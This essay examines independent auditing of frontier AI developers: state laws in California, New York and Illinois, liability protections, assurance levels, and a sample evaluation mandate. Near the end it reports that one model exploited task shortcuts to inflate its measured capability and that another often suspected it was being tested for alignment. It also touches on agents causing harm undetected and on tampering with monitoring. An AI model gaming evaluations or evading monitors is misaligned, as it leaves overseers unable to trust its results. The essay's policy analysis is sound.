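SB 813 creates an official status, *independent verification organisation*, for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose this status. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and successful applicants must report on their standards every year.

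According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version covered both checks on compliance with state law and assessments under an "advanced safety standard". That standard would have given these auditors something to measure against. Amendments on 24 August removed the instructions for the state to develop such standards, so California will decide who is competent to assess AI risk without deciding what result is good enough. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still called the rest of the scheme premature.

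The legislators had a reasonable excuse for not setting a standard, since one written by officials could easily have been out of date before it took effect. SB 813 also sets up working groups to help identify standards, and their members include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups may agree on a common criterion, but the companies would then be helping to write a criterion they may later be assessed against.

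AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors also may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. That rule would apply to a case like that of the METR team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if the work counted as a covered audit. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that ban.

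### New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new disclosure rules closely follow California's. Developers must disclose how they use third parties and how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire outside evaluators.

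The original bill required an annual independent audit, which legislators later removed. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, they removed it before passing the bill in June 2025, but Cooley describes the audit as part of the original Act. An early text from the New York State Senate also required safeguards to prevent an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

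Hochul objected that the bill she received imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The phrase "unreasonable risk" is vague, but courts have long experience of deciding what is reasonable, and it would have let them judge the risk itself. The amended text replaces the phrase with a requirement that each developer describe its own thresholds, not with a more precise limit.

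A clause in the amended Act, published by the New York State Senate, also leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or organisation is responsible for a catastrophe. An evaluator that had tested the model and found no problem would be an obvious candidate for blame. The clause does not make that argument any stronger, and the Act does not change anyone's duties under other laws.

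In July 2026 a bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) proposed bringing back the audit by requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The verifier would also report where a framework needed "additional clarity and detail", and whether the developer's public statements were inconsistent with the findings. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary. If a framework allowed release when the risk was "low" without defining the word, the verifier could tell the public that nobody could check compliance. The bill went to committee.

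### The annual audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks the auditor and can pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify a firm as an auditor. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

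The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and describes any material departure from the rules. A lead auditor signs the report, so at least one person's name is publicly linked to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

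The Act does not specify how far a developer can depart from the rules and still comply "substantially", so the auditor has to decide. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to gather and report evidence, not how to judge whether a model is too dangerous. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one of several ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition determines which dangers the framework has to cover, but not the probability at which a developer must stop.

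If a developer has no audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and gives victims no new right to sue. Like New York's law, it leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer cannot use the audit to shift its responsibility to the auditor.

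DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the auditors that large developers hire. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system would work.

An older audit law in New York City has no pass mark. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool favours candidates of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish the results, but the law does not require it to stop using the tool even if the results are terrible. The published figures might still help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination.

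### Following a framework and being safe enough

Suppose an AI developer's framework promises, "We will test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and we will not release it if our safety team judges the risk unacceptable." An auditor finds that the company ran the tests and that the safety team met and recorded the risk as acceptable. The auditor can accurately report that the company complied, even if the team's judgement was badly wrong.

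Suppose the company had promised to hold back any model that let more than 5 percent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in a trial of at least 200 people. The auditor could check the trial's size, its result and the model's release date. The auditor could not say whether 5 percent was a wise limit, but outsiders could debate it because they would know the figure.

Compliance audits are useful even when a company's framework is vague. An auditor with access to the company's records has a good chance of finding out if it skipped a promised test or left a filter broken for months. But somebody also has to judge the framework itself, and the annual audit in Illinois does not cover that.

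The best evidence of how much the frameworks leave open comes from SaferAI, a non-profit group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100 percent if it dealt with it as well as possible. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8 percent, and the median was 18.

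Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company broke its commitments.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had for each criterion.

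| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks, including how much is acceptable | 17% | 28% |

A company that wants better governance can copy most of what it needs from its competitors, but they offer little help in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because nobody in the industry has written a good criterion for it.

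The scores need some care because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. Some of the grades depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of one company, G42, which came third. The study covers the version of Anthropic's policy before version 3. These limitations probably do not explain why all twelve companies did so badly on the same point.

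The study suggests pairing each danger threshold with a safeguard threshold that the company must meet if its model reaches the first. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the company's filters would have to block at least 99.9 percent of attempts to get that help. The company would also have to show why this keeps the remaining risk below a stated maximum, and pause if the filters fell short. An auditor could check nearly all of this.

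The state laws give companies a reason to avoid such precision. California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, and the most exact promises are the easiest to catch a company breaking. A fine of $1 million matters little to the largest developers, but a public finding that a company broke its safety policy could hurt it much more. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. An auditor using the final version would have had no such thresholds to apply.

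### Protecting audited developers from lawsuits

An earlier version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for submitting to outside assessment. Private bodies approved by California's attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The victim already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the formal change may have been modest. But a jury told to presume that the company was careful might well find it hard to conclude otherwise.

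Supporters of such protection argue that developers need a reason to volunteer for an audit, because it costs money and an unfavourable report would help anyone who later sues. They also argue that protection makes the law more predictable, because a certifier judges the developer's precautions without the hindsight a jury would have. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a similar bargain in 2025, in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

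One precedent is an Ohio law that, since 2018, has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised, published cybersecurity standard. But AI developers have no published standard to follow.

Opponents worry that protected companies will take less care. Suppose a safeguard costs $8 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the developer must pay for the accident, the safeguard saves it $10 million on average and is worth buying. If certification means victims win only half the time, the average saving falls to $5 million and the developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

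The objection no longer applies if the certifier requires the safeguard, so the case for protection depends largely on what the certificate requires. Under the dropped proposal, certifiers would have written their own requirements, subject to minimum rules from the attorney general, and developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could have set high minimums to prevent this, but that would have meant writing much of the missing criterion.

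Protecting certified developers from liability could also leave victims with nobody to sue and the whole loss to bear. Courts are often reluctant to hold evaluators liable, as the cargo owners found after the *Nicholas H* sank.

Supporters can fairly reply that lawsuits are a weak safeguard against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets and victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. This is a good reason not to rely on liability alone, but a weaker reason to reduce liability for smaller accidents, where companies can pay and lawsuits encourage them to be careful.

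California's SB 813, as enacted, is a compromise under which an audit carried out under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury a favorable audit, and a victim can use an unfavorable one or argue that a favorable one examined the wrong things. The rule will have little effect until the agency and its working groups identify a standard.

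## Ways to close the gap, and how far each goes

Developers and evaluators can write a standard into their next contract without waiting for California's working groups to identify one. The contract can also specify who makes the decision, who must respond to the evaluator's findings, and when those findings go out of date. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 would improve the evidence that outsiders collect, but fewer would require anyone to explain why that evidence was good enough.

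### Publish the criterion

A published criterion gives a court or a parliament something to judge by, which better access and cleverer tests cannot do. A criterion works best when meeting it has a consequence. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is reached when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. An evaluator who thinks Anthropic has reached the threshold can therefore ask to see both measures.

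If nobody can defend a number, a developer can still publish its safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying those claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not usually make claims precise enough to check. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because nobody can develop standards from opaque judgements. The two ideas are compatible, since a developer can publish a rough claim with its evidence now and replace the claim when the science improves.

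A criterion also has to specify how hard the evaluator should try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the claim they tested, the exact system, the budget, and how they checked that the result was valid. It cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a model can break into a network because one used ten times the budget. The playbook covers how to test a model, but not how good the result has to be or who decides.

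The disadvantage for the developer is that a regulator can more easily disprove a precise claim. Publishing a threshold also does not ensure that it is a good one.

### Grade the assurance

Readers also need to know how much confidence an evaluator's conclusion deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The costs below are the paper's loose estimates.

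| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor may conclude | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
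| 2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access to important systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | We repeated the company's own tests, and it followed its release rule this time | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine any decision | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
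| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The auditor depends less on the company's word at each higher level. At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, it bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They count METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

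The levels help prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*, in which an auditor is right about what they examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's engineers use a version with more permissions and fewer filters. A reader who sees "level 1" knows that the auditor may not have examined the engineers' version.

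But the levels grade the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. At level 4, an auditor could be certain that a company's safeguards are terrible. Even a level 4 audit cannot show that a company is within its risk limit if the company has never set one. A company could also advertise a "level 2 audit" in a way that makes customers think the model itself was graded.

### Make a named person decide and reply

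A developer can name the person who will decide whether to release a model, and require that person to answer each of the evaluator's findings in writing beforehand. The person might answer that the company has fixed the problem, disagrees with the finding, or accepts it and will go ahead anyway, but must give reasons in each case. This closes the part of the gap that comes from deferring to the evaluator, because the person can't answer a specific finding by saying that experts looked at the model.

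The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, partly supports this. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal processes, not a replacement, and leaves developers to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Its list of what makes an assessment effective covers the evaluator's rigour, expertise, access and security, but not a reply from the developer.

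There are partial precedents. METR (2026) included an appendix explaining how its two reviews of Anthropic's February report differed, and promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinion. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of an open model, gpt-oss, together with OpenAI's follow-up. Such exchanges show readers how a company responded to criticism, but they concern the quality of the company's report or tests, so a reply about the decision to release would have to go further.

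A finding also has to reach someone with the power to act on it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends clear escalation mechanisms, and Brundage and colleagues want boards and executives to receive the full, unredacted audit report. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies don't give the findings much weight.

The named person can still make a bad decision and defend it badly. Lawyers will also want the reply to be as bland as possible, since anyone who later sues the company will ask for it. A contract can make a bland reply harder to give by requiring an answer to a specific question, such as what result would have led the company to delay the release. If the chief executive takes the blame for everything, people lower down who ignored a warning may escape blame, as Thompson feared.

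### Let the evaluator admit limits and disagree

An evaluator can narrow the gap by stating which questions it did not answer. Apollo will do this in both of its reports on OpenAI, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could at least see how much they were relying on METR's judgement.

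Anthropic defends this reliance in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), arguing that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra's objection applies to whatever the evaluators have to leave out. The dispute is hard to settle in general because a recipe for an attack and an embarrassing test score are both "sensitive". A contract can distinguish the two by listing the permitted reasons for a redaction.

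Publishing dissent, as the AI Evaluator Forum letter recommends, is a partial substitute for publishing the evidence. If two teams see the same secret data and disagree, the public at least learns that the data do not settle the question, but this requires a second team.

An evaluator should also be able to refuse to reach a conclusion. Financial auditors do this with a "disclaimer of opinion" when they cannot get enough evidence, and American securities regulators generally do not accept accounts that come with one. An AI evaluator's refusal needs a similar consequence. Otherwise a developer could withhold the important documents, prevent the evaluator from reaching a conclusion, and release the model anyway.

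These measures don't help if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. A contract can protect both employees and evaluators from retaliation.

### Accredit evaluators and change who pays them

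The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the non-profits it has discussed pilots with would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so donors can evidently support at least one large evaluator, though they can also lose interest.

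Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish the firms that audit American companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation. Evaluators would have to explain their work to someone other than the client. The proposal also includes standard contract terms, to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. From level 3 upwards, the audited company could not pay the auditor.

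One way to arrange that is a common fund. If six developers each paid in $2 million, the fund could pay for a level 2 audit of each developer, and for a second team to repeat it, at the lowest estimated price. The fund, rather than the developer, would choose the auditors. An auditor who criticised one developer could still work on the other five.

The Federation of American Scientists would use public money instead. It wants federally funded research centres to assess the government's cyber benchmark. Their sponsor agreements limit how much outside work they can take, so they do not depend on developers. The federation concedes that adding an assessor takes time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. However, the centres depend on the government and may find it awkward to tell the Defense Department that its benchmark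 is poor.

Accreditation, like California's new status for auditors, would not settle what result is good enough. It can also favour large consulting firms that can afford the paperwork over small research groups that know the subject better.

### Fix when the evaluator has to look again

The green placard on the CTV Building had no expiry date. AI systems change far more often than buildings do, for instance when a developer connects a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds.

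A trigger can be a date or an event, such as a new release or a serious incident. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR tied its pilot exercise with four developers to a period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, rather than to a model release. That makes sense for risks from models that a company uses internally, because there may be no release.

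Agreeing on which changes trigger a new review stops a developer from citing a review of a system that no longer exists. But the developer usually knows about a change first, so the evaluator needs automatic notice or some way to check. Triggers that are too sensitive would also take evaluators' time away from important updates and spend it on trivial ones.

### Where the proposals conflict

In October 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposed that developers work with METR on three subjects. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. It would also examine whether the developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. METR aims to inform the public, and each subject calls for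 an analysis rather than a pass or a fail.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) is more sceptical about assessment in general. The centre, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example, which it thinks was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

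| Source | Main recommendation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Analyse incidents, control of internal agents, and the speed of AI research | Would do the work itself; takes no payment for it but needs developers' cooperation |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Design assessments around the harms that matter most to people | Campaigns for the rights of people whom technology affects |
| Federation of American Scientists | Separate setting the standard from checking it; publish criteria for trusted partners | Promotes a larger role for science in government |
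| Frontier Model Forum | Use outsiders to support internal assessments, with the minimum necessary information | Its members are AI developers |
| OpenAI | Report the claim, system, budget and validity checks | Develops the models and chooses its own evaluators |
| Brundage and colleagues | Audit whole companies, with deep access | Several authors work for organisations that could do the audits |

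The sharpest conflict is over access. The Forum's "minimum information necessary" would be enough to check one narrow claim, but an auditor looking for unnoticed problems cannot know beforehand which documents will matter. A developer that decides what is necessary can therefore limit what the auditor finds.

They also disagree about what to look for. METR concentrates on AI systems that escape human control, while the Center for Democracy and Technology worries about neglecting the harms that affect people most. Both could be right about the danger and still compete for the same evaluators. OpenAI advises evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding product. This makes technical sense because a poor setup can hide what a model can do, but evaluators should be free to use a better setup than Codex.

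### A vague request rewritten as a mandate

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to "confirm that this model is safe to release". The evaluator could send back the following mandate, which uses invented figures.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | With its safeguards on, does the model give prohibited help with biological weapons in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts? |
| System | The exact version that the developer will release, as confirmed in writing by its head of engineering |
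| Evidence | 3,744 attempts, which the evaluator picks at random from a large secret collection; and 20 working days in which five specialists look for a single trick that defeats the safeguards on many topics |
| Threshold and decision rule | "Met" if the evaluator finds no prohibited answer and no such trick; "not met" in every other case, including when the evaluator cannot finish |
| Burden of proof | On the developer |
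| Not examined | Cyberattacks, harmful behaviour that no user asked for, and whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, by name |
| Duty to respond | Before release, the chief executive publishes an answer to each finding, and reasons for any release after "not met" |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes its findings, limits and any dissent; the developer may remove only details that would help an attacker |
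| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its filters, connects a new tool, or learns of a serious failure |

The number of attempts comes from the formula for clean samples, which requires 2,995 attempts to support "below 0.1 percent" with 95 percent confidence. The number rises to 3,744 under the mandate's assumption that the evaluator recognises only 80 percent of prohibited answers. The result applies to attempts like those in the collection. The specialists' search is included because a determined attacker will not pick attempts at random.

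The rule is so strict that a model that gives a prohibited answer only once in 10,000 attempts, ten times better than the limit, would still have about a 26 percent chance of failing the random test. If the evaluator made about 5,930 attempts and allowed one prohibited answer, the confidence would be the same and that chance would fall to about 8 percent. The developer can pay for the larger test or accept more false alarms, but it has to choose before it sees the results.

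Each kind of error now has someone to answer for it.

| What goes wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The limit of 1 in 1,000 was far too high | The chief executive, who accepted it |
| The evaluator recognises far fewer than 80 percent of prohibited answers, because of careless work | The evaluator |
| The developer supplied a safer version than the one it released | The head of engineering, who confirmed that they were the same |
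| The evaluator did everything properly, but a model above the limit passed by luck | The chief executive, who accepted a 5 percent chance of this |
| The developer released the model after "not met" | The chief executive |
| The developer loosened a filter and did not order a new test | The chief executive, who cited an expired result |
| Criminals used the model for a cyberattack | The chief executive, who released it without this evidence or got the evidence elsewhere |

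The chief executive's name appears often because the mandate leaves every judgement about acceptable risk with the developer. At the limit, 10,000 attempts by would-be attackers would produce about ten prohibited answers. The chief executive has to explain why that is tolerable or what else would stop the attackers. The evaluator may publicly call the limit reckless but does not have to defend the limit. A court could still divide legal liability differently.

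### The box-ticking objection

Many people who have worked under formal audits would expect this mandate to make things worse. They would expect the developer to train its model to pass, and expert evaluators to fill in the required items and stop looking once the 3,744 attempts are over, instead of following their curiosity. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, admit that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to assess instead of what is most dangerous.

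Two tests of OpenAI models show how misleading a filled-in box on a form can be. METR measures a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 at first seemed to manage tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that it had exploited shortcuts in some of them. In the other test, Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. A tick in a box for "no deliberate underperformance" would have been accurate but would have left out those signs, which were the most interesting result.

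The best reply is that a criterion can require this kind of curiosity. METR and Apollo found these problems by reading what the models had done, and a mandate can oblige every evaluator to read a sample and report anything odd. It can also reserve time for unscripted work, like the specialists' 20 days. A result of "met" does not oblige anyone to release the model, so the chief executive still has to consider whatever the formal test left out. Reviews can also be empty without a criterion, as at Brumadinho, where the engineers who signed for the dam had no official minimum to meet for liquefaction.

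The reply depends on protecting the unscripted search. When time is short, an evaluator will finish the 3,744 attempts, because anyone can see if they are missing, and cut the search from 20 days to five. The mandate should therefore treat a shortened search as unfinished and the result as "not met". If the specialists find something alarming but unrelated to biological weapons, they need the right to publish it, and the chief executive has to answer it like any other finding.
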